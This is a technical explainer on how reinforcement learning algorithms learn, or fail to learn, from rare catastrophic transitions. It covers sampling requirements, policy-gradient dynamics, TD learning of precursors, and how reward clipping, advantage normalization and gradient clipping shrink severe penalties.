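# How reinforcement learning algorithms learn from rare high-stakes transitions

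## Rare high-stakes events and how a reinforcement learner learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent observes a situation, picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way.

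Most of the data a reinforcement learner trains on is routine, but a few records matter far more than the rest, such as a single crash in months of test driving, a link failure that cut off a network, or an answer that a human reviewer marked as unacceptable. A *rare high-stakes event* is a transition (one recorded step of experience) that seldom appears in the training data but greatly changes which behaviour is best. The agent may never encounter such an event. If it does, the algorithm may reduce the event's severity before the update, discard the record too early, let ordinary data outweigh it, or learn from it and later lose what it learned. Which of these happens depends on the algorithm.

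### The working parts of a learner

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard formulation. Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state s and the agent chooses an action a. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing, which gives a probability to each action in each state:

π(a | s)

In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, θ.

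A *transition* is the record of one step. It holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state:

(sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The *return* is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Because the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, delay alone can greatly reduce an event's weight. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 10,000 that arrives 100 steps after the action that caused it counts as a loss of about 3,660 in that action's return.

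The *value function* is the average return from a state when the agent follows its policy from there:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The related quantity Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the action does than the policy's average in that state.

The agent has to estimate these averages from experience. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does so after every step, without waiting for the episode to end. The *TD error* is the gap between the old prediction and the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

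δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The algorithm moves V(sₜ) by a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the idea with a drive. The driver expects a 30-minute trip, but ten minutes in, the rest looks likely to take another 35. The forecast is now 45 minutes, so the driver knows the error is 15 minutes well before arriving. A catastrophe produces an extreme error. If the predicted value was 1 and the episode ends with a reward of −10,000, the TD error is −10,001.

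*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate the direction in which a small change of θ would raise the average return, J:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that makes the action taken more likely. The algorithm multiplies this term by the return, so a positive return raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the return's size. As Murphy explains, estimates of this gradient vary widely between samples, and many algorithms reduce the noise by using the advantage instead of the return.

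An *on-policy method* learns from data that the current policy or a very similar one produced, so it needs fresh data after each update. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, is on-policy. An *off-policy method*, such as Q-learning, can also learn from data that older or different policies produced. It makes better use of each sample but is harder to keep stable.

A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, from which an off-policy learner draws its training batches. The learner can use the same transition in many updates, so an agent that has failed only once can keep learning from that failure for as long as the transition stays in the buffer.

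An *importance weight* corrects for data from the wrong distribution. It is the probability of a sample under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. If a simulator generates failures once in 10 trials and the real rate is once in 1,000, each simulated failure gets a weight of 0.01. The two distributions often come from two policies. The *behaviour policy* produced the data, and the *target policy* is the one the algorithm is learning about. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the standard textbook account of these ideas.

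### The risky action

A small invented example shows most of the difficulty. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives +1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001. There is only one state and no discounting, so an action's value is its average reward. All figures for this example are calculated from this setup, not taken from a published experiment.

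The risky action has an expected reward of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −9.001 per trial, so an agent that knew the probabilities would never take it. But an agent that has to learn by trying may well prefer it, because the chance that 1,000 trials contain no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, every recorded reward is +1 and the risky action looks better than the safe one.

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Chance | Average reward on record |
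|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +1 |
| 1 | 37% | −9 |
| 2 | 18% | −19 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −29 or lower |

Each failure shifts the estimate by ten, and the estimate is close to the true value only if exactly one failure occurs. The standard deviation of a single trial is about 316. The standard error of an average (its typical distance from the true value) is 316 divided by the square root of the number of trials. After 1,000 trials it is still about 10, which is larger than the value being estimated. Reducing it to 1 takes about 100,000 trials.

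An agent needs fewer trials to choose the right action than to estimate the risky action's value accurately. A single failure in the first 10,000 trials makes the average negative, and about 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of at least one failure. An agent that keeps and averages every outcome will therefore probably switch to the safe action fairly soon, after one catastrophe.

Many reinforcement learners don't average over all past outcomes, though. Suppose the estimate is +1, the learning rate is a constant 0.1, and a failure occurs. The estimate drops to about −999. If the agent keeps taking the risky action, 66 successes in a row bring the estimate back above zero, and a run of that length has a probability of 94%. An agent can make those trials if it keeps exploring or is evaluating a fixed policy, but a purely greedy agent would switch to the safe action at once.

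### How many trials it takes to rule out a failure

If each trial fails with probability ε, n trials all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nε) for small ε. This probability is about 37% after 1/ε trials, 14% after 2/ε and 5% after 3/ε. Showing with the customary 95% confidence that a failure rate is below ε therefore takes about 3/ε trials, even if none of them fails.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the rule with a self-driving car. Suppose the manufacturer decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that fails more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return, and the company would be better off not deploying it. But the company has to drive the car at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is safer than that.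 (The paper's appendix mistakenly puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/ε experiments, where ε is the failure probability, above one half; the formula beside it gives 14%.) The problem also arises in simulation, where the paper studies agents that fail as rarely as once in 110,000 episodes.

More severe failures also increase the number of trials needed. Uesato and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard guarantee for averages of bounded quantities, under which that number grows with the square of the range of outcomes. For the risky action, with a range of 10,001, the inequality gives about 150 million trials to get within 1 of the true value at 95% confidence. The figure of 100,000 above is much smaller because it uses the true variance, which a learner that has yet to see a failure doesn't know. The learner's thousand rewards are all +1, so their sample variance is zero,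 and a textbook confidence interval computed from them would give +1 with no uncertainty.

### Why the average is not at fault here

Maximizing average return is sometimes the wrong goal when catastrophes are possible, but the risky action is not an example of this. Its average is −9.001 against 0, so an agent that maximized the true average would avoid it without any added caution. The same holds for the car, whose expected return turns negative if it fails too often. The hard part is estimating the average from samples that mostly lack the decisive event, and then retaining that estimate after the event has passed.

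If the loss is 500 instead of 10,000, the risky action is worth about +0.5, and anyone who still wants the agent to avoid it disagrees with the objective. *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the theory of choice under risk. A person faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 15. Going without insurance costs only 10 on average, yet the theory predicts that most people would buy it. Resolving that disagreement requires a different objective rather than more data, because both sides can agree on every probability.

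### Three sources of rarity

We have assumed so far that the risky action has some chance of failing each time the agent takes it, and that every failure is recorded. Real training data can contain too few failures for three separate reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Some events are rare no matter what the agent does. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) give the examples of links failing in a computer network and a gust of wind rolling over a robot on rough ground. They model the environment as a mixture of two sets of dynamics. In each state s, a rare event occurs with a small probability ε(s), and when it does, what happens next doesn't depend on the agent's action. Otherwise the normal dynamics apply, and the action matters. Their definition also requires that leaving out the rare events would change the value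 of at least one state by a large amount. Since the agent's choices don't affect ε(s), more exploration won't produce more link failures, but a simulator with an adjustable failure rate can.

In other settings the event is rare because the policy seldom takes the action that causes it, which is often a sign of success. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, observe that many environments contain catastrophic states that an optimal agent would rarely or never visit, and that deep reinforcement learning agents tend to return to these states after forgetting that they exist. ("Catastrophic" here means that a designer or overseer has declared the outcome unacceptable; in toy problems it stands in for real harm.) According to *Trial without Error* (2017), ordinary agents avoid catastrophic actions only after trying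 them, and even then the rate of catastrophes in its experiments appeared to settle at a low level above zero. More exploration would provide more examples to learn from, but outside a simulator it would also cause more real catastrophes.

The event may also happen and go unlabelled. A bank audits only a small share of its transactions, and a reviewer reads only a small share of a model's answers. Labels are scarce mainly because they are expensive. Uesato and colleagues count human supervision among the costs that dominate real-world testing, and in *Trial without Error* a person had to watch the agent and block every catastrophe at the start of training.

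Missing labels cause a different problem from missing events. Suppose auditors check a random 1% of the risky action's trials, and any failure they don't check is recorded as an ordinary +1. The average recorded reward is then about +0.9, and collecting more trials won't correct it. The recorded average turns negative only when auditors check more than about 10% of trials. A learner that knows the audit rate can correct the error by using only the audited trials, or equivalently by giving each of them a weight of 100 and the others a weight of zero. The corrected estimate is −9.001 on average, but labelled failures occur only about once in 100,000 trials, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many trials to see the same number of failures as it would if every failure were labelled.

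Lee and colleagues describe a related human error. Even in an environment that never changes, people may treat an unlikely event as impossible and rate its reward as better than it is. Lee and colleagues prove that these misperceptions leave a gap from the best policy even when estimation error is zero.

The sources of rarity can also combine, and then their probabilities multiply. Suppose an agent has learned to choose the risky action in only 1% of steps. If 0.1% of those choices lead to failure and 1% of all steps are audited, a labelled failure appears about once in ten million steps. Designers can raise the failure rate with a simulator and the audit rate with a larger oversight budget, but they want to keep the agent's share of risky choices low.

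## How on-policy methods learn from events they seldom sample

An on-policy method needs fresh data from its current policy, so if that policy rarely takes the action that leads to a catastrophe, the method rarely gets evidence about that outcome. Most of the problems this causes appear even in a single update.

### One update, with and without the failure

A policy that chooses between the risky action and the safe one can have a number θ for each action and convert these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^θ. The log-odds of the risky action are then z = θ(risky) − θ(safe), so its probability p is 50% when z is 0, about 99% when z is 4.6, and about 1% when z is −4.6.

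Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, write out REINFORCE for problems like this one, which have a single state and go by the name of bandits. After the agent takes action a and receives reward R, the parameters change as follows, where α is the learning rate:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + α(1 − π(a))R

θ(b) ← θ(b) − απ(b)R, for every other action b

Each risky choice therefore changes z by 2α(1 − p)R. A safe choice pays 0 and changes nothing.

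Suppose p is 50% and the learner collects a batch of 100 trials, 50 of them risky. If none of the risky trials fails, each raises z by α, for a total of 50α. If one fails, the batch lowers z by 9,951α, a change about 200 times as large. On average a batch lowers z by 450α, but about 95% of batches contain no failure and make the risky action slightly more likely. The learner depends on the other 5% to correct these increases.

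An actor-critic method adds a second learned function, the critic, which estimates values and so reduces the noise in the policy's updates. The common kind of critic estimates only the state's value V. In this example, it doesn't make up for a failure missing from the batch, because V reflects the failure's penalty but not which action caused it. Suppose the critic is perfectly accurate, so that V = −4.5. A success then has an advantage of +5.5 and a safe choice one of +4.5. In a batch without a failure, the 50 successes raise z by 275α and the 50 safe choices lower it by 225α, which again leaves a net change of +50α.

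A critic that estimates Q(s, a), a separate value for each action, does record this. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (Molaei, Paczolay et al., 2026) gives the corresponding policy update, which multiplies ∇ log π(a | s) by the critic's value for the action taken. If the critic's value for the risky action is an accurate −9, the 50 risky choices lower z by about 450α in every batch, whether or not one of them fails. But the critic still has to learn that value from the same rare failures and then retain it.

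### Actions the policy never tries

If the agent never takes an action, that action's reward never enters the update. Its probability can still change, because probabilities must sum to one. The second line of the rule above lowers the untried action's parameter when another action is rewarded and raises it when another action is penalized. Penalizing ordinary mistakes can therefore make an untried catastrophic action more likely.

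In a neural network, the actions and states also share parameters, so an update about one situation changes the policy in others. This can help, for example when a network that learned to avoid one cliff edge also avoids the next. But whether the update makes an untried action more or less likely depends on how the network represents the two situations, and if the change is wrong, the agent has no reward from that action to correct it.

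### How fast a harmful action fades

Once the policy does sample the harmful action, the same update rule gives the speed at which it disappears. Suppose the action costs C on average and the alternative costs nothing. On each step the agent takes the harmful action with probability p, and z then falls by 2α(1 − p)C on average. The expected change in z per step is −2αCp(1 − p). Under softmax, a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

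dp/dt = −2αC p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p is there because the agent has to take the action to learn from it. The other is there because softmax probabilities move slowly near zero. When p is small, 1/p grows by 2αC per step, and after a long time

p ≈ 1/(2αCt)

The expected number of harmful choices is the sum of p over time. From a small starting probability p₀, it is about ln(1 + 2αCp₀t)/(2αC), which grows without limit, but only logarithmically in t. A more severe penalty makes the action rarer in exact proportion, so the expected loss per step, pC, comes to 1/(2αt) whatever the penalty.

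For the risky action, C is 9.001. The values in the table come from the formula with a learning rate of 0.00001. At this rate, one failure changes z by at most 0.2.

| Fall in the risky action's probability | Steps | Risky choices | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 50% | 600,000 | 570,000 | 570 |
| 50% to 1% | 600,000 | 31,000 | 31 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 5 million | 13,000 | 13 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 50 million | 13,000 | 13 |

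If the policy begins with a strong preference for the risky action, most of the catastrophes happen at the start. Later, each tenfold reduction in the probability of that action takes ten times as many steps as the one before but adds only 13 catastrophes.

Published bounds match this rate. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied the same update with exact gradients, meaning the learner knows every action's true average reward. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, a learning rate of 2/5 and equal starting probabilities, they proved that the expected shortfall from the best action is at most 5K²/t and that the accumulated shortfall grows no faster than log t. They also proved that the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best actions. For two actions worth 0 and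 1, these bounds are 20/t and about 0.17/t, and the formula above gives 1.25/t, which lies between them.

Real learners have to estimate gradients from sampled rewards. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved a 1/t rate for this case too, but with a learning rate of Δ²/(40K^1.5 R³), where R is the largest possible reward or loss. For the risky action, that learning rate is about 7 × 10⁻¹³, and the formula predicts that reducing its probability from 50% to 1% would take about eight trillion steps. The guarantee is useless in practice here because the learning rate shrinks with the cube of the largest loss.

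*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the restriction but gives a weaker guarantee. It proves that, in bandits with bounded rewards and no ties, the algorithm converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof depends on showing that the learner never settles on a single action forever. With two actions, this means that it takes the harmful one infinitely often, at ever longer intervals. Convergence can also be slow. The paper reports an experiment with four actions, mean rewards from −0.4 to 0.2, little noise, and ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best action at the end. None of these problems included a rare severe loss.

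Learning speed also depends on the starting policy. In a three-action example with exact gradients, Mei, Xiao and colleagues compared two starting policies that each gave the worst action a probability of 94%. The first gave the best action 5% and the second-best 1%, and the second swapped those two values. The first policy was close to optimal after 100 updates, while the second initially moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. With many states, the delay can be far longer. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) cites a proof by Li and colleagues that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or worse to make substantial progress.

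Many implementations also add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the policy random. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that it speeds up convergence, but to a different policy that gives every action a positive probability. With a bonus weight of 1, the risky action keeps a probability of about 1 in 8,100. Catastrophes then continue at a constant rate of about one every eight million steps, so their total grows in proportion to time instead of its logarithm.

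### When one failure makes a large step

The 1/t law assumes that each update is small, and a loss of 10,000 easily breaks that assumption. At a learning rate of 0.01 and p = 50%, a single failure lowers z by 100. The risky action's probability drops to about 10⁻⁴⁴, so in practice the agent never takes it again.

The effect depends heavily on when the failure comes, because of the factor 1 − p. Suppose a policy starts with a 50% chance of taking the risky action, the learning rate is 0.1, and the action always succeeds at first.

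- A failure after 100 successes lowers z by about 105 and eliminates the action.
- After 1,000 successes, p is 99.5%, and a failure lowers it to just under 1%. About 30 further successes would bring it back to 50%, which takes roughly 750 steps and has a 97% chance of happening without another failure.
- After 3,000 successes, p is 99.8%, and the same failure lowers it only to 95%.

After n successes, 1 − p is about 1/(2αn), so a failure lowers z by about 10,000/n, whatever the learning rate. A failure therefore changes the policy less after a longer run of successes.

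In a network with shared parameters, a large update for one situation also changes the agent's behavior in others. Suppose z in each situation is a weighted sum of features, and a harmless situation overlaps with the dangerous one by a tenth. An update that lowers z by 100 in the dangerous situation lowers it by 10 in the harmless one. If the agent used to take the action half the time in the harmless situation, the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000. Practical algorithms limit such steps, for example by clipping updates or normalizing advantages, but this also discards some information about how bad the failure was.

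### Lucky runs and hot stoves

Small samples can make the learner rate an action too high or too low. A learner that has seen no failure overrates the risky action and keeps taking it, so it eventually corrects the error, but only after a catastrophe. If a failure comes unusually early, the learner may underrate an acceptable action and stop taking it, so the error persists because no new data arrive.

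Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the second error the *hot stove effect*. They argued that people and organizations can appear averse to risk or change because they learn by repeating whatever has succeeded. The name alludes to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

The agent should take the milder version of the risky action, in which the loss is 500. But some agents average all their rewards and abandon the action for good once the average falls below zero. A single failure in the first 500 trials is enough to cause this, and there is a 39% chance of one. Counting later failures, about half of these agents eventually give up the better action. The same rule protects the agent when the loss is 10,000.

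A softmax policy usually makes an action less likely without dropping it, but the bias remains. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero. A bad start has more influence on the final average because fewer new samples dilute it. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17, while one of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Denrell proves that the bias holds for any payoff distribution if better first results always lead to larger samples. Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, are right on average, but with normally distributed payoffs and priors most of them still underestimate. In all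 these cases the bias of a plain average disappears as samples accumulate, but this happens slowly for a learner that has almost stopped sampling the action.

A recent experiment shows policy-gradient learners getting stuck in this way. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in simulated advertising auctions against an opponent that always bid 5. Bids below 5 lost and earned nothing, while higher bids won but cost more, so the best bids were just above 5. The agents started with bids around 10 and learned to bid lower. With an actor-critic at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, all three runs improved, then fell to almost zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. An update had moved the bids below 5, so the agent stopped winning and could no longer learn what winning was worth.

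Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at high reward in every setting the team tested, with three runs per setting, but the actor-critic still collapsed in some. The rare events were profitable wins, so the experiment did not test catastrophes directly, but the mechanism is the same. An update can change the policy so that it rarely samples the evidence against that update.

### Learning from near misses

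In the running example, the failure immediately follows the action, but many real failures come at the end of a sequence, such as a skid, then a drift across the lane, then a crash. The states leading up to the failure, called precursors, occur more often than the failure itself. Whether a learner can use them depends on how it estimates values.

A Monte Carlo estimate averages the complete returns observed from a state, which is how REINFORCE scores an action. A temporal-difference estimate instead uses the estimated value of the next state, so it can combine data from many partial sequences.

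Suppose a failure requires six stages, each leading to the next with probability 1/10, and the episode otherwise ends safely. From the first stage, the chance of failure is one in a million. Monte Carlo needs about 100 failures to estimate this to within 10%, or about 100 million episodes. A learner that can start from any stage only needs to estimate six probabilities of 1/10 and multiply them. It reaches the same accuracy with 5,400 observations of each stage, about 32,000 transitions in total.

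Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, proved a general version of this advantage. They studied systems with n states and measured relative error, the error as a fraction of the true value, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million risk has a tiny absolute error but is useless. In the rare-event problems they tested, the relative variance of Monte Carlo grew exponentially with n. They proved that the relative variance of least-squares TD, which estimates the transitions between states from a batch of data and then solves for all the values at once, grows at most as fast as n³. This bound requires that reasonably likely short transitions connect the states and that long jumps are rare. A learner can then estimate each short transition well, even if it has seldom or never observed the whole path.

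The proof also requires that the data cover all the starting states fairly evenly, which on-policy data usually don't. When Cheng and Weare drew starting states in proportion to how often the system visits them, the error of TD grew exponentially too, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate. The six-stage example has the same weakness if every episode begins at the first stage, because the agent then reaches the sixth only once in 100,000 episodes. The product of the six estimated fractions is then equal to the share of episodes that ended in failure, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. TD has an advantage over Monte Carlo when many different routes pass through the same precursors, or when a designer can start episodes at those precursors.

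Two other limits matter for actor-critic methods. First, the theorem covers a separate table entry for each state, not a neural network, and Cheng and Weare note that ordinary online TD, which updates after each step, converges very slowly when the event is rare. Second, a critic that relies on its own estimates can be badly wrong. Kumar and colleagues examined one critic shortly before a collapse, in a state with two auctions left. Bids just above the threshold were worth about 15 and bids below it about 10, but the critic's estimates implied about −5 and 0, so it ranked the losing bids above the winning ones. Smaller steps would only have slowed the policy's move toward the losing bids.

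### Gradient search against direct search

Direct policy search avoids these step-by-step estimates. It runs candidate policies, scores each by its total reward, and generates new candidates near the best ones. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with a policy-gradient method when the events that matter are rare.

Their agent met a series of potential partners and had to decide how much to invest in cooperation and whom to accept. The share of partners willing to cooperate at all was 100%, 50%, 20% or 10%. An episode ended with the first successful cooperation, which could give a reward of up to 50. Episodes could last longer when willing partners were rarer, so that the agent could always expect up to about 100 meetings with willing partners.

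The direct method was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. The gradient method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The team tested PPO with a small network and a large one. They ran each combination 24 times, with 200,000 episodes per run.

| Method | Median score of final policies, all partners willing | Average performance, 10% of partners willing |
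|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 47.6 | 46.2 |
| PPO, large network | 47.0 | 35.7 |
| PPO, small network | 45.6 | 24.9 |

PPO had matched CMA-ES when every meeting counted, so rarity accounts for most of the difference. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difference to the many PPO updates based on mostly zero-reward steps, which contained little information. With few willing partners, PPO agents also became less selective and invested less.

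The result doesn't carry over easily to catastrophes. The rare events were opportunities, and longer episodes let every candidate policy encounter enough of them. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that CMA-ES is expected to be robust under these conditions, because it uses only the total reward for each episode. If direct search scored each policy on 100 trials, about 90% of the policies that always took the risky action would have no failures, and the search would rank them above the policy that always took the safe action.

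## How clipping and normalization shrink a severe outcome

Even when an agent samples a failure, the −10,000 rarely reaches the network at full size. Most algorithms first clip or rescale rewards, errors or gradients, because networks become unstable when they train on numbers of very different sizes. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) partly explains this instability. Under plain gradient descent on squared errors, changes to a network's lower layers grow with the square of the targets, so targets ten times as large produce changes a hundred times as large. Across 57 Atari games with raw scores, typical gradient sizes differed by a factor of more than a million, and no single learning rate suited them all.

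Each of these steps solves a real problem, but several also change which action looks best.

### Clipping rewards

The deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning program that learned to play Atari games from screen images, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to +1. Clipping turns the risky action's −10,000 into −1, the same value it would give a loss of 1. The action's average reward becomes 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = +0.998. Even with unlimited data, a perfect learner would now choose the risky action at any failure rate below 50%.

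Clipping also removes differences between ordinary rewards in Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in *Ms. Pac-Man*, an agent trained with clipped rewards gets the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, although ghosts are worth far more points. But clipping can help by accident. In *Time Pilot*, an agent trained with clipped rewards shot at everything and outscored an unclipped one that targeted the valuable mothership.

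Clipping also limits the size of a safety penalty. *Trial without Error*, the 2017 human-intervention study, included baseline agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the best return an agent could earn, so an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The Space Invaders baseline used DQN with clipped rewards, so its penalty could not be that large. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of +1 at every step adds up to a return of 100, so a single −1 can reduce the best possible return by at most 1%.

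PPO may not need reward clipping at all. *DNA* (2022) reports no advantage for it over reward normalization in PPO-type agents on Atari.

### Clipping the TD error

DQN also clips the TD error to between −1 and +1. This leaves the reward inside the target unchanged but limits how far any single transition can move the estimate. It is equivalent to using the gradient of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

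If the failure were certain, this would only slow learning down. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of +1 would reach zero after ten failures and −10,000 after about 100,000. With a rare failure, it changes the answer. The estimate q settles where the upward and downward steps balance:

0.999 × (1 − q) = 0.001 × 1

This gives q ≈ +0.999. A squared loss would give the mean outcome, −9.001, but heavy clipping moves the estimate close to the median, +1. With a limit of κ instead of 1, the estimate is about 1 − 0.001κ, which is negative only when κ exceeds 999. A designer can't choose that limit in advance without knowing how bad and how rare the failures are.

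*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) defends robust losses with the example of an agent walking along a cliff. The agent only has to rank stepping off below walking on, and fitting the exact size of the penalty for falling may make the network less accurate elsewhere. This argument works because stepping off always leads to a fall. When an action leads to a severe outcome only occasionally, its ranking depends on the size of the penalty.

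Patterson and colleagues also propose a version that avoids the shift towards the median. They average the TD error over outcomes in each state before applying the Huber function, instead of applying it to each sampled error. If each state has its own table entry, the solution is still the true average. In a test where the first state had a 1% chance of ending the episode with a reward of −1,000, their Huber objective had a slightly more accurate solution than the squared one. This version is harder to optimize because an unbiased gradient needs two independent samples from the same state or a second learned function.

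### Standardizing advantages

Many policy-gradient implementations normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, normalizes the rewards of several answers to the same prompt in the same way.

Suppose N − 1 outcomes are equal and one is worse by d. The mean lies d/N below the ordinary outcomes, so the failure deviates from it by −d(N − 1)/N and every other sample by +d/N. The variance is

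[(N − 1)²d²/N² + (N − 1)d²/N²] / N = (N − 1)d²/N²

and the standard deviation is d√(N − 1)/N. Dividing by it cancels d:

failure: −√(N − 1)

every other sample: +1/√(N − 1)

| Samples in the batch | Failure | Each other sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 100 | −9.95 | +0.10 |
| 1,000 | −31.6 | +0.03 |

A penalty of 10 and one of 10,000 therefore give the same update. Some implementations divide by N − 1 instead of N when they compute the variance, which changes the failure's value to −(N − 1)/√N, or −2.47 for eight samples. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two samples, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

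When the ordinary outcomes differ, a larger penalty shrinks the normalized differences between them but doesn't change the failure's own update. In a batch of eight, a difference of 1 between two ordinary outcomes becomes about 0.3 with a penalty of 10 and 0.0003 with a penalty of 10,000. A more severe failure therefore mostly reduces what the learner can learn from the rest of the batch.

Standardization can reverse what the agent learns on average. In the earlier example, a batch of 100 trials, half of them risky, changed the log-odds z by +50α without a failure and by −9,951α with one. With standardization, the failure-free batch has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so its update doubles to +100α. The batch with a failure has a standard deviation of 995, so its update shrinks to −10α. Because 95% of batches contain no failure, the average change is about +95α, and more batches of this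 size won't correct it. Here, a batch needs about 8,000 trials, with four failures on average, before the average update makes the risky action less likely.

This is consistent with the large-sample theory. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that as the group size G grows, GRPO's update recovers the direction of the ordinary policy gradient, with a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/G. But when the decisive event occurs once in 2,000 samples, a group of eight or even 100 is far from that limit.

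Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges trivial signals. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation and added a small reward for predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining variation in reward came from this bonus, and the division turned it into a full-sized advantage. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and all three agents ended with success rates of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division, agents with the bonus performed as well as agents without it.

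A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. In a group of eight, the failure then gets an advantage of about −8,751 and each success gets about +1,250, which preserves the severity of the failure but also the instability it causes. Omitting the division can also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size. In the tool-use experiments of *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote correctly formatted output 76% of the time after standard GRPO training and 0% without the division, although its accuracy barely changed.

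### Clipping and rescaling gradients

Gradient-norm clipping comes later, after the algorithm has combined the samples into one gradient g. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit c, the algorithm shortens it to c:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

The gradient keeps its direction, so a batch with a failure still pushes the policy away from the risky action, but it has less influence relative to other batches. If the gradient is an average over the 100 trials, a failure-free batch raises z by 0.5α and a batch with one failure lowers it by 99.5α. A limit of 1 leaves the increase unchanged but cuts the decrease to about 1.4α, so the average update favours the risky action. With a limit above about 7, the average update would still go against the risky action. The Space Invaders agent in *Trial without Error* had a limit of 10, but its rewards were already clipped.

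The optimizer can have a similar effect. Adam, the usual choice for neural networks, divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam appeared to neutralize much of the difference in scale between Atari games. At Adam's usual settings, a single gradient 10,000 times the normal size moves a parameter by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, and so does one 100,000 times the normal size. The outlier also inflates the running estimate, which makes ordinary updates smaller than usual for roughly the next 10,000 steps. A larger penalty mainly prolongs this slowdown, whose length grows with the logarithm of the penalty.

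The effect of scaling rewards depends on the divisor. Dividing every reward by a fixed 100, as *Trial without Error* did in Road Runner, keeps the failure 10,000 times as large as a success. Dividing by each batch's standard deviation keeps this ratio within a batch but not between batches. In a batch of 100 risky trials with one failure, the failure becomes about −10 and each success becomes 0.001. In a batch without failures, a success becomes far larger because the standard deviation is much smaller.

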